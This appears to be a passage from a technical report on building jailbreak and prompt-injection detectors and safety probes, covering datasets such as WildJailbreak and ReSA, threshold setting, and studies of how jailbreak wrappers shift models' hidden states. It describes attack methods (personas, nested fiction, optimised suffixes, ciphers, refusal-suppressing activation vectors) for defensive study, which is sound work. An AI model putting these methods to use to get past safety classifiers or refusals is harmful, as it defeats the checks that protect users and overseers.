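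Model-written rewrites need this test most, because the model may soften a harmful request. It might turn a request for help with a theft into a question about how shops prevent theft. If the rewrite keeps the label "harmful", the probe learns to flag harmless questions on sensitive topics. Sharma and colleagues say their transformations of the training data, which include paraphrases and jailbreak techniques, preserve its meaning. Developers can't assume this of model-written rewrites, so they should check the labels, by hand or with an automatic filter, or drop any doubtful rewrites.

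### False alarms from attack-form detectors

Detectors that target the form of an attack also flag harmless prompts that are not attacks under any definition. Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject test set in *InjecGuard* to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of prompt injections and in a collection of benign prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113, including "ignore". GPT-4o-mini used these words to write 339 harmless sentences, a third with one of the words, a third with two and a third with three.

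Four open-source detectors wrongly flagged more than 40% of these sentences. Fomin found that one of the four, ProtectAI's, flagged only 4.2% of the benign prompts in his benchmark, so its false alarms were much more common on prompts that shared words with attacks. Another of the four, Deepset's, flagged 82.4% of Fomin's benign prompts, even though they were ordinary ones.

Li and Liu tried a remedy that resembles crossed training at the level of single words. They ran their detector on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 benign sentences containing those tokens, which Li and Liu added to the training data. The resulting detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary benign prompts and NotInject, 30.8% ahead of the best open-source alternative. The peer-reviewed version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025),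 reports a lead of 30.4%. Some of the gain on NotInject may arise because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences from the same instructions. NotInject also contains only benign sentences with suspicious words, not wrapped benign prompts.

More recent detectors do better. Meta reports that the second version of Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private English benchmark at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 21.2% for the first. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained an injection detector on generated, context-aware examples in *CAPTURE*, which reduced both false alarms and misses on their own test data.

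*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested general safety classifiers on NotInject. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing, and two others flagged at most 3.5% even when sentences had three trigger words. Granite did worst, flagging 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These classifiers were not built mainly to find injections, so the difference from Li and Liu's four detectors is probably due partly to what they were built to detect and partly to progress.

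Content filters that target harm have the same weakness as the probes tested on XSTest, which flagged safe questions that contained alarming words. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) traces many of the filters' errors to terms like "bomb" or "Nazi party" in historical or medical discussions. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Wrapping benign requests won't fix these errors, because the training data needs benign examples on sensitive topics.

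### The base-rate objection

Suppose the developer has chosen harm as the target and checked that the labels are right. It may still be a mistake to make style independent of the label. The argument has four steps:

1. In real traffic, wrapped prompts are much more often harmful than plain ones.
2. A detector should use any feature that changes the probability of harm.
3. Crossed training stops the probe from using style.
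4. The probe is therefore less accurate on real traffic than it could be.

In the two-coordinate model, ignoring style costs 8 points of accuracy if ρ is 0.8 in real traffic.

An example with invented rates shows why style matters. Of 100,000 prompts, 2,000 are wrapped, and 40% of the wrapped prompts and 0.5% of the plain ones are harmful. A probe unaffected by style catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of benign ones in both groups.

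| | Wrapped | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 800 | 490 |
| Benign prompts | 1,200 | 97,510 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 640 | 392 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 12 | 975 |
| Share of flagged prompts that are harmful | 98% | 29% |

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by 80, the ratio of the probe's flag rate on harmful prompts to its flag rate on benign ones. The odds rise from 0.67 to 53 for wrapped prompts and from 0.005 to 0.4 for plain prompts. A flag is therefore almost always right for a wrapped prompt but wrong most of the time for a plain one. A developer who knows this should require stronger evidence before flagging a plain prompt.

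The assumed 1% false positive rate may also be too low. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-2's hidden states and set its threshold to flag 5% of the benign prompts in Dolly. The probe flagged 19.8% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users.

The first step is the weakest because the evidence on how often wrapped prompts are harmful is poor. *WildChat* (2024) found that many of the jailbreak prompts in its logs were exact copies of ones circulating online. This makes known templates easy to recognise but doesn't show how many contained harmless requests. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) cites an earlier finding that role-play framing correlates strongly with jailbreak intent, but that correlation comes from labelled training data and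 may reflect how researchers chose the examples. In ToxicChat, 1.75% of prompts are jailbreaks, but this figure excludes harmless wrapped prompts because Lin and colleagues define jailbreaking as a special case of toxicity.

The rate must also differ between wrappers, because many people use personas for games, stories and language practice, but few have an innocent reason to add an optimised string of gibberish to a question.

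### Replies to the objection

Attackers can change their style, however. *JailbreaksOverTime* trained a detector on one month of data. It missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later, as new jailbreaks appeared. But retraining the detector every week on its own predictions kept the average miss rate at 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Style can therefore remain useful if the developer keeps updating the detector and attackers change slowly. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Attackers who do know about it would have more reason to look for a new wrapper, but that wrapper would also have to get past the model's safety training, which limits the styles they can use.

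Another reply is that the false alarms all fall on people who used a wrapper for something harmless. In the invented traffic, a rule that flags every wrapped prompt catches 62% of harmful requests and flags only 1.2% of benign ones, but it blocks every one of these people.

The most direct reply is that crossed training need not discard the evidence from style. It keeps that evidence out of the probe, and the developer can add it back afterwards. If the probe's score z is well calibrated and its training set has equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts in each style, z estimates the logarithm of how much the content raises or lowers the odds of harm. The log odds for a prompt of style s in real traffic are then

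z + ln(π_s / (1 − π_s)),

where π_s is the share of prompts of that style that are harmful. With the invented rates, the second term is −0.41 for wrapped prompts and −5.29 for plain ones. If a new role-play game brings in many harmless personas, the developer can change one number instead of retraining the probe. The formula assumes that the probe reads harm equally well in both styles, and a wrapper that obscures the request would need its own calibration.

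In the two-coordinate model at ρ = 0.8, adding the style term raises the ρ = 0 probe's accuracy from 84% to about 93%, slightly better than the probe that learned style in training. But it also raises the false positive rate on wrapped benign prompts from 16% to 54%. The probe that learned style in training also gained accuracy by flagging more harmless persona users, but with an added style term the developer can see this trade-off and choose how much weight to give style.

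The objection is strongest for wrappers with almost no innocent use, such as optimised suffixes, and for systems where a flag only sends the prompt to a second, more careful classifier. In those cases, ignoring style would discard good evidence of harm, and a false alarm only uses some extra computation. The objection is weakest where a flag blocks the user and harmless personas are common, as on a role-play or creative-writing service. Most developers don't know what share of their wrapped prompts is harmful, so it is safer to train the probe to ignore style and add a style term only after measuring that share in their own traffic.

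## Building a training set in which style and harm vary independently

A probe for harm can learn to ignore a wrapper only if the wrapper appears around both harmless and harmful requests. Developers can build such a training set in seven steps.

1. Collect plain harmful requests and plain benign requests on matching topics. If a harmful request is about picking a stranger's lock, its benign counterpart should be about locks too, not about bread.
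2. Choose one pool of wrappers and draw from it for both classes with the same probabilities, without looking at the label.
3. Leave the same share of each class plain.
4. Check that each wrapped prompt still deserves the label of the request inside it, and drop or relabel any that doesn't.
5. Compute ρ for the whole set, and the share of harmful prompts for each wrapper.
6. Train the probe. Keep every version of a request, plain or wrapped, on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the probe may score well on the test by remembering requests.
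7. Set the threshold on further prompts that include wrapped benign ones.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a detector trained on plain harmful prompts flagged 78% of provocative but benign prompts wrapped in a jailbreak template. With wrapped benign prompts added to its training data as negatives, the detector flagged none of the wrapped benign prompts and still caught every harmful prompt, plain or wrapped. The original detector had never trained on wrapped prompts, so its false alarms did not come from a correlation between style and label. The direction it had learned for harm seems to have overlapped with the effect of the template. The second detector had presumably seen the test template in training, which makes the task easier than handling an unfamiliar template.

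### Matching requests and sharing wrappers

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, followed most of this procedure. They took harmful requests from 31 public datasets and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite each one as a real person might type it, then write a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is about which makes passable stage money. Some words, such as "never", could still appear mostly in harmful requests or mostly in harmless ones, so Wu and Wei tracked these words during generation and had them added to the opposite kind of request in later pairs.

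They then put both prompts in each pair inside the same wrapper, drawn from a pool of 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings, including rot13, which shifts each letter thirteen places. Both prompts ended with the same refusal from the assistant, so only the request differed. This jailbreak set has no plain prompts, but the unwrapped pairs form a separate dataset. Combining the two would give a developer harmful and benign requests, both with and without wrappers.

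Pairing balances harmful and benign requests exactly within every template, whereas independent random draws balance them only on average. If 500 templates each received four randomly drawn requests, about 31 would contain only harmful requests and another 31 only benign ones.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives a reason to match topics as well. It tested probes trained on broad harmful and harmless collections on 70 harmful requests and 70 closely matched harmless ones. A harmful request could score higher than its harmless match, but the two groups' scores overlapped across pairs, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the harmful requests would also flag many harmless ones on other topics. The result shows a drawback of training on unmatched topics, but it doesn't show that matching them would remove it.

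Kale and Vishwanath's work on injection probes provides more direct evidence. After training on the standard data, their own classifier flagged 57% of clean twins (the same moments without the injected text). Adding clean twins to the training data cut this to 22%, while adding clean moments from other points in the conversation cut it only to 45%. Matched examples helped more because the probe could no longer use position as a clue.

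Adding the matched clean requests, however, only reduced false alarms on harmless text in the attack's format from 96% to 89%. The rate fell further only after Kale and Vishwanath also trained on harmless examples in that format. Matched requests and shared wrappers remove different clues, so a training set needs both.

### Balance within each template

Steps 2 and 3 aim for ρ = 0, which a developer can check from four counts. If a set has a wrapped harmful prompts, b wrapped benign, c plain harmful and d plain benign, the correlation is

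ρ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

In the two-coordinate model, ρ = 0 is enough to make the style weight zero, but that model has only one kind of wrapper. A real set has many, and individual wrappers can be unbalanced even when ρ = 0 overall, because their imbalances cancel out. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 prompts.

| Style | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
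| Plain | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Template A | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Template B | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| Template C | 100 | 150 | 40% |
| All wrapped | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Here ρ is (300 × 200 − 300 × 200) divided by a positive number, which is 0. But every prompt in template A is harmful, so the probe can lower its training loss by scoring everything in that template high, and it will flag harmless requests that use it. Most prompts in templates B and C are benign, so the probe can also lower its loss by scoring prompts in those templates slightly too low, and it will miss some harmful ones.

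Each template's harmful share shows the problem more clearly than its correlation with harm. The correlation between using template A and being harmful is only 0.33, even though all of its prompts are harmful, because template A covers a tenth of the set. To fix the set, the developer could move 50 benign requests from template B and 50 from template C into template A, which leaves 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in each.

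Another check is to predict the label from style alone. In this set, guessing the more common label for each template is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% in a balanced set. The same test works for features that are harder to put in a table, such as prompt length, language, or the model that wrote the wrapper. If a simple classifier can predict the label from those features, a probe may be able to as well.

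### Failures that counts don't show

A set can have the right counts for every wrapper and still fail because the wrapping process treats harmful and benign requests differently.

Rewriting models are a common source of mislabeled examples. A safety-trained model asked to disguise a harmful request may refuse, and if its apology stays in the data, the probe learns that apologies are harmful. More often, the model complies but softens the request. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), the paper behind the WildJailbreak dataset, describes two filters for rewritten attacks, one that removes off-topic prompts and one that removes low-risk prompts. In attacks on the chat model Vicuna-7B, the filters left the final success rate unchanged at 95.1% but cut the average number of attempts needed from 3.64 to 2.46. Many of the unfiltered rewrites presumably no longer contained the harmful request.

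Filtering is therefore necessary, but it can create a new difference between the classes. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting a model's refusals from removal, kept a rewritten harmful prompt only if a judge rated it equivalent to the original and a safety classifier still marked it unsafe. Comparing the rewrite with the original is a good test for label changes. Using the classifier is riskier, because a classifier that is given only the rewritten prompt will also reject harmful requests that are disguised too well for it to recognise. The remaining harmful prompts will be less disguised than the benign ones, and the probe will be trained on few of the well-disguised attacks that matter most.

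Optimised suffixes are also difficult to apply to benign requests, because the algorithm searches for tokens that make the model begin to answer a particular harmful request. A model already answers a question about bread, so a search run on that question has little to improve and may stop near its starting string. A suffix copied from a harmful request may contain tokens related to the original topic, which would look out of place after a question about baking. In either case, a probe could infer the label from the suffix. A better method is to optimise each suffix on one group of harmful requests and then attach it to other requests, both harmful and benign.

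Small imbalances matter here because these suffixes are so conspicuous. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* measured the perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a language model) of successful attacks on Vicuna-7B. Suffix attacks averaged about 4,063, while PAIR's attacks, which use ordinary language, averaged about 9.

Researchers who study attacks also tend to keep only the ones that worked. This makes sense for testing chat models, but benign requests can't be filtered the same way because they don't need a jailbreak to get an answer. If the developer filters individual prompts, the harmful half of the data will contain effective wrappers and the benign half will contain all kinds. The developer can avoid this mismatch by filtering wrappers instead of prompts, dropping a template from both classes if it rarely works.

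Finally, a large training set may contain few styles. If 100,000 prompts come from ten templates, the probe trains on only ten examples of style. Using few templates also makes measurements less precise. If a probe's false positive rate varies between templates with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over ten templates has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points, whether each template has 100 prompts or 10,000. With Wu and Wei's 261 wrappers, the standard error would be about 1 point.

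### WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak was the first safety training set with all four combinations of style and harm, according to *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. It was designed to train chat models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, so every prompt comes with a model response.

They first looked for jailbreaks in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They kept about 16,850 prompts that came from conversations a moderation tool had flagged and that drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. The team read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, such as setting up a fictional scenario or telling the model how to begin its reply. GPT-4 then searched the rest for these tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 instances, which the team grouped by similarity into 5,688 clusters. The real prompts contained about six tactics each, so a single tactic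 is usually only one part of a wrapper.

GPT-4 also wrote the plain requests. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk. The benign ones use alarming words innocently, as in XSTest, or discuss sensitive topics in a harmless way. GPT-4 and a second model, Mixtral-8×7B, then rewrote plain requests of both kinds. For each rewrite of a harmful request, the team sampled between two and seven tactics from the 500 most common clusters, and it treated the benign requests similarly. The final counts were:

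| | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 | 50% |
| Wrapped | 82,728 | 78,706 | 51% |

The correlation between wrapping and harm is about 0.01, so by this measure the two vary almost independently in the set. The set also has far more varied styles than ten templates could provide, although 500 clusters of tactics are still a limited sample and two rewriting models produced all the wrapped prompts.

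It is harder to establish that each tactic is balanced across harmful and benign prompts, because the rewriting model sometimes leaves out sampled tactics that don't suit the request. The harmful share for each sampled tactic therefore describes the instructions given to the rewriting model, not the style of the finished prompts. If the model leaves out a tactic more often for benign requests than for harmful ones, the tactic will predict the label even though it was sampled equally for both.

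The wording of the prompts differs between the classes. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* lists the most common three-word phrases in each cell. "I want you" occurs about 11 times per 100 wrapped harmful prompts and about 4 times per 100 wrapped benign ones. "Imagine you are" is more common in the benign prompts, occurring about 15 times per 100, compared with about 8 per 100 in the harmful ones. One likely reason is that the team removed some wrapped harmful prompts with common openings like "Imagine" and "You are a", and the paper mentions no such step for the benign ones.

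The plain cells differ more. "How can I" occurs 7,466 times in the plain benign prompts but is not among the 25 most common phrases in the plain harmful ones, so it occurs there at most 415 times. A probe trained on WildJailbreak could learn that questions beginning "How can I" are safe, even if it learned to ignore the wrappers. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of phrasing misled their probes, so developers should probably rewrite some of the plain prompts before training a probe on WildJailbreak.

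The team discarded wrapped harmful prompts that its classifier rated low-risk, and kept wrapped benign prompts only if the same classifier rated them low-risk. This removes many mislabeled prompts, but it also removes correctly labeled prompts from both classes that the classifier gets wrong. A probe may therefore do better on held-out WildJailbreak prompts than on real prompts.

To test what each cell contributes, the team fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on general instruction data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mixture had 50,000 prompts from each cell. The table shows four kinds of error, the first two measured on new wrapped prompts made with WildJailbreak's method and the last two on plain requests from HarmBench and XSTest.

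| Cells included | Answered wrapped harmful | Refused wrapped benign | Answered plain harmful | Refused plain benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 8.8% |
| Both harmful cells | 0.2% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Both wrapped cells | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 6.8% |
| Wrapped harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both plain cells | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6.4% |

One model was trained on both wrapped harmful and wrapped benign prompts, and another on the same data without the wrapped benign prompts. Leaving those prompts out raised the refusal rate on wrapped benign prompts from 2.8% to 54.8%. It also reduced the share of wrapped harmful prompts that the model answered, but only from 2.5% to 1.0%.

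Refusals on XSTest barely changed, from 6.8% to 7.2%, so a developer who tested for over-refusal with only plain prompts, even alarming ones, would have missed the problem.

The wrapped benign data also seems to have helped against attacks. On a separate collection of human-written jailbreak templates, the attack success rate was 16.0% with it and 44.3% without it. This is surprising if benign examples only teach a model when not to refuse. The model may have learned to detect the harmful request itself because the wrapper no longer predicted the label, and this may have carried over to other templates. But the model without the benign data may also have trained on fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

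The results also support keeping some plain prompts in both classes. When trained without any plain prompts, the model answered 20.8% of HarmBench's plain harmful requests, compared with 3.1% when trained on all four cells.

These results come from fine-tuning chat models, which changes the network that produces the hidden states. Training a probe leaves that network unchanged, so the probe can't learn to ignore a wrapper if the hidden states don't keep harm separate from style. The ablations make it plausible that wrapped benign data would reduce a probe's false alarms, but they don't show by how much.

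### ReSA

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, built a later dataset, ReSA, by adding three existing attack methods to WildJailbreak. They ran each method on 10,000 plain harmful and 10,000 plain benign requests. PAIR redrafts a prompt until it succeeds, as described earlier. GPTFuzzer mutates human-written templates and keeps the variants that work best on a target model. PAP rewrites a request using personas and role-play. The counts after filtering were:

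| Style | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12,412 | 16,179 | 43% |
| WildJailbreak rewrites | 15,050 | 19,822 | 43% |
| PAIR | 3,359 | 4,003 | 46% |
| PAP | 3,999 | 4,823 | 45% |
| GPTFuzzer | 355 | 424 | 46% |

The harmful share is nearly the same in every row, and ρ is about 0.005. ReSA is therefore balanced by attack method as well as overall, unlike the set of 1,000 invented prompts. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* gives no counts for individual GPTFuzzer templates, so we can't tell whether each one is balanced.

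GPTFuzzer adds little variety. Cao and colleagues kept only its ten most effective templates, so the 779 remaining prompts average about 78 per template. This selection doesn't itself reveal the label, because the same ten templates wrap both harmful and benign requests, but it limits what a probe could learn about the GPTFuzzer family.

PAIR has a different weakness. A harmful request may need several rounds of redrafting, but a benign one should usually succeed on the first draft because it contains nothing harmful for the model to refuse. The harmful PAIR prompts in ReSA may therefore be more elaborate than the benign ones, even though the same procedure produced both. Cao and colleagues don't report the number of rounds for each class. A developer could remove this difference by recording how many rounds each harmful prompt took and redrafting the benign prompts the same number of times.

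The filtering also depended on the class. Cao and colleagues had an uncensored model answer the harmful prompts and an ordinary chat model answer the benign ones. They kept harmful prompts only if a safety classifier labelled the answer unsafe, and benign prompts only if it labelled the answer safe. Classifying the answer is better than classifying the prompt alone, because a well-disguised request still produces a recognisably harmful answer. But if a wrapper confuses the uncensored model, the filter removes the harmful prompts in that wrapper and may keep the benign ones. Counting the prompts in each wrapper before and after filtering would reveal such cases.

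Cao and colleagues used ReSA to train chat models that draft a summary of their answer and check it for safety before replying. Like the WildJailbreak team, they did not train probes on their data.

### Adding data to one class

Adding more harmful examples to a weak probe's training set, as some developers do, can help it catch more harmful requests without making it any better at telling them from benign ones. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe on harmful requests from AdvBench and benign instructions from Alpaca, then tested it on XSTest, which pairs alarming but safe questions with unsafe ones. Kwon then added a second harmful source, MaliciousInstruct, to the training data and repeated the test.

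| Harmful training data | Average score, unsafe prompts | Average score, safe prompts | Safe prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.49 | 0.21 | 12% | 0.79 |
| AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct | 0.89 | 0.61 | 64% | 0.78 |

The average score rose by 0.40 for both unsafe and safe prompts. The AUROC stayed about the same, so the second probe was no better than the first at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. A developer who looked only at unsafe prompts would have mistaken the higher scores for a large improvement.

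Neither version of the training set contained wrappers, but the mechanism may be similar. If the phrasing of the new harmful requests was closer to XSTest's questions than the phrasing of Alpaca's instructions was, the probe could lower its loss by treating that phrasing as a sign of harm. Benign requests in the style of MaliciousInstruct would have prevented this. The higher proportion of harmful examples may also have contributed, since it can raise the constant in the probe's formula and therefore every score. In either case, a higher threshold would undo much of the damage, but performance would only return to roughly that of the first probe.

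*INSEP* enlarged one harmful pool from 1,627 prompts to 5,056 by paraphrasing prompts and translating them into another language and back, but did not enlarge the benign pools this way. Translated text often has slightly unusual wording, which in a set like this would appear only on harmful prompts. Developers should apply any transformation, including a wrapper, to the harmful and benign classes at the same rate.

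### The number of labels and the threshold

Wu and Wei's results give a rough guide to how many examples a probe needs. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labelled examples, and measured the error E as 1 minus the AUROC. As the number of labels D grows, the error falls from 0.5, which is chance, towards a floor that depends on the size of the model:

E = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N), with F = A·N^(−α).

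N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and A, α and B are constants that depend on the task, the model family and the type of probe. For the task of telling true statements from false ones, the constants for the Qwen2.5 models were A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. With these values, a 7-billion-parameter model has a floor of about 0.10. The formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000, so increasing the number of labels from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only about 0.04.

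These figures are for a probe that uses every layer and every token. A probe that uses only the last token at one layer has fewer weights (3,584 instead of 100,352 on the 7-billion-parameter model) and gets close to its best performance with fewer labels. On Qwen2.5, the larger probe performs better once labels are plentiful. A developer with a few thousand crossed examples may therefore do better with the simpler probe.

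The formula also holds for jailbreak prompts, with different constants, but it depends on the number of prompts, not the number of wrappers. Wu and Wei's largest jailbreak set has about 3,800 prompts per wrapper, and the test prompts come from the same dataset, so the formula doesn't predict how well a probe would do on a wrapper outside the pool. Once the error has levelled off, adding a new wrapper would probably help more than adding another thousand requests in an old one.

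The last step is setting the threshold, and using the wrong prompts to set it can undo the benefits of balanced training. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe threshold chosen to block 1% of a general instruction collection blocked 26% of the benign prompts in the test benchmark. Benign prompts in jailbreak templates differ even more from ordinary instructions, so a developer who sets the threshold without them can't be sure how many of them the probe will flag.

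Adding wrapped benign prompts in realistic proportions to the data used to choose the threshold isn't enough, because they are rare. Suppose 2% of benign prompts are wrapped, and the probe flags 20% of those but only 0.1% of the plain ones. The overall false positive rate is about 0.5%, which looks acceptable, but four out of five false positives are wrapped prompts. The developer should measure the false positive rate separately for plain and wrapped benign prompts, and for each common wrapper if there are enough examples, then choose a threshold that keeps every rate within the limit. These prompts should not include any attack family reserved for a held-out family test, because a family that influenced the threshold is no longer held out.

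## Whether harm stays readable inside a wrapper

Crossed training can stop a probe from responding to the wrapper, but the hidden states must still contain some other signal of harm. If a wrapped harmful prompt and a wrapped benign one produce the same hidden states, no training set will enable the probe to distinguish them.

### Additive, weakening and removing wrappers

The two-coordinate model has assumed so far that harm is equally easy to read in plain and wrapped prompts. Suppose instead that a wrapper multiplies the harm coordinate by a constant κ, so that for wrapped prompts

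x₁ = καy + noise.

The wrapper still adds its usual shift to x₂. An additive wrapper shifts the hidden state but leaves the harm signal intact (κ = 1). A weakening wrapper reduces the signal (0 < κ < 1), and a removing wrapper eliminates it (κ = 0), which could happen with a cipher that the model has not decoded by the layer the probe reads.

With α = 1 and ρ = 0 in training, the probe gives style no weight and its threshold is 0. It misses a wrapped harmful prompt whenever the noise outweighs κ, and by symmetry it flags wrapped benign prompts at the same rate.

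| κ | Miss rate on wrapped harmful prompts | AUROC, wrapped harmful against wrapped benign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.64 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

Moving the threshold helps little. At κ = 0.25, a threshold low enough to catch 84% of wrapped harmful prompts would also flag 69% of wrapped benign ones. At κ = 0, any threshold flags the same share of both. More balancing can't help either, because ρ is already 0.

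A real hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so a wrapper might also move the harm signal instead of shrinking it. Suppose the signal is on x₁ in plain prompts and, at the same strength, on a third coordinate, x₃, in wrapped prompts. A probe trained on plain prompts uses only x₁, so it misses 50% of wrapped harmful prompts, just as it would if the signal had disappeared. A probe trained on a crossed set weights x₁ and x₃ equally and misses 24% of harmful prompts, wrapped or plain. It does worse on plain prompts than the first probe, which misses 16%, because it picks up noise from both coordinates, but it does far better on wrapped ones. Crossed training may therefore work even when a probe trained on plain prompts fails on wrapped ones.

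### Comparing wrapped harmful prompts with plain ones

Many studies of jailbreaks measure how far a wrapper lowers a harmful prompt's harm score. This doesn't separate a shift in all scores from a narrowing of the gap between harmful and benign prompts. Suppose plain harmful prompts average 1, plain benign prompts average −1, and a wrapper lowers every score by 1.5. Wrapped harmful prompts now average −0.5, which looks harmless next to the plain prompts. But wrapped benign prompts average −2.5, so the gap is still 2. Only a comparison with wrapped benign prompts can show whether κ has changed.

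Two studies from 2024 lack that comparison. Their models are now several generations old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests and studied four chat models. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with mostly the same words. They subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones to get a harmfulness vector. They measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the hidden states of successful jailbreaks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

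In most of the models, successful jailbreaks had a much lower similarity at the end of the instruction than the same requests without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The size of the drop didn't track how well an attack worked. A wrapper that hides the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. An "evil confidant" persona caused a smaller drop in Qwen 14B and succeeded on 97% of requests. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

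Cosine similarity can also fall when the harm component stays the same. A hidden state of (1, 1, 0), with harm on the first coordinate, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the harm direction. If a wrapper adds 3 to the third coordinate, the similarity drops to 0.30, although the harm coordinate is still 1. A wrapper that only adds another component can therefore appear to weaken the harm component.

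Ball and colleagues also computed a jailbreak vector for each type of attack, the average difference in hidden states between a request with the jailbreak and the same request without it, which estimates the shift δ. Vectors from different types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so the shifts overlapped. They then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a vector, often one from a different type of attack, from the model's hidden states. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. When they added jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers to 27% to 93% of them, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

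These interventions are good evidence that the shared part of the shift causes models to stop refusing. They don't show that the model could still distinguish harmful from benign requests inside the wrapper. All the requests were harmful, so an intervention that made the model refuse everything would have produced the same result.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes in *JailbreakLens* instead of using a single averaged direction. The training data consisted of AdvBench requests and safe counterparts, all without wrappers. GPT-4 wrote the counterparts by changing the meaning of the requests, for example from "how to steal personal information" to "how to protect personal information". On Llama-2-7B, the probes' accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth layer onwards.

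He and colleagues then ran the probes on seven kinds of jailbreak. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most of the attacks as safe, though they were also less accurate there. Results varied more between attacks in later layers. DeepInception, which nests a request inside several levels of fiction, looked safe to the probes at every layer, as did CodeChameleon, which turns the request into a code-completion task. By the final layers, the probes classified the rewrites from PAIR and from AutoDAN, an evolutionary method, as harmful.

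The probes separated harmful from harmless plain requests with 99% accuracy, but this doesn't explain why they failed on DeepInception. The wrapper could have removed the harm signal, moved it, or pushed every prompt towards the probes' safe side. Running the probes on harmless requests inside DeepInception would have tested whether the wrapper made every prompt look safe, and training new probes on both harmful and harmless wrapped requests would have tested whether the signal had moved.

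### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

The studies from 2024 also read the hidden states at a position where they may reflect the coming reply more than the request. A chat template adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that the reply comes next. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's message with those at the last marker in three chat models. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model went on to answer had hidden states like those of harmful requests it refused. At the last marker, their hidden states were more like those of harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

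Zhao and colleagues tested the difference with an intervention. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the message and a refusal direction at the last marker, again by subtracting averages. Then they followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No", and normally it answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's hidden states increasingly changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions had represented harm, both should have changed the answer. The intervention is stronger evidence than a difference in averages because it shows that the model's judgement of harm depends on the harmfulness direction.

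This distinction changes how to read the earlier results. Ball et al. took their main measurements at the tag that ends the instruction. When they averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, similarity dropped less in every model except MPT 7B. He et al. read the last token. When they translated their probes' directions into words, two of the three kinds of probe gave "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. They took this as a sign that the probes had found a safety concept, but a probe that detected upcoming refusals would produce the same words. Such a probe could be highly accurate on plain requests, because models usually refuse the harmful ones, and still fail on jailbreaks that stop the refusal.

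Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that reads the end of the message and measures whether a prompt is closer to the average of 100 harmful examples or the average of 100 harmless ones. They tested it on prompts that had jailbroken each model.

| Model | Optimised suffixes caught | Templates caught | Persuasive rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
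| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

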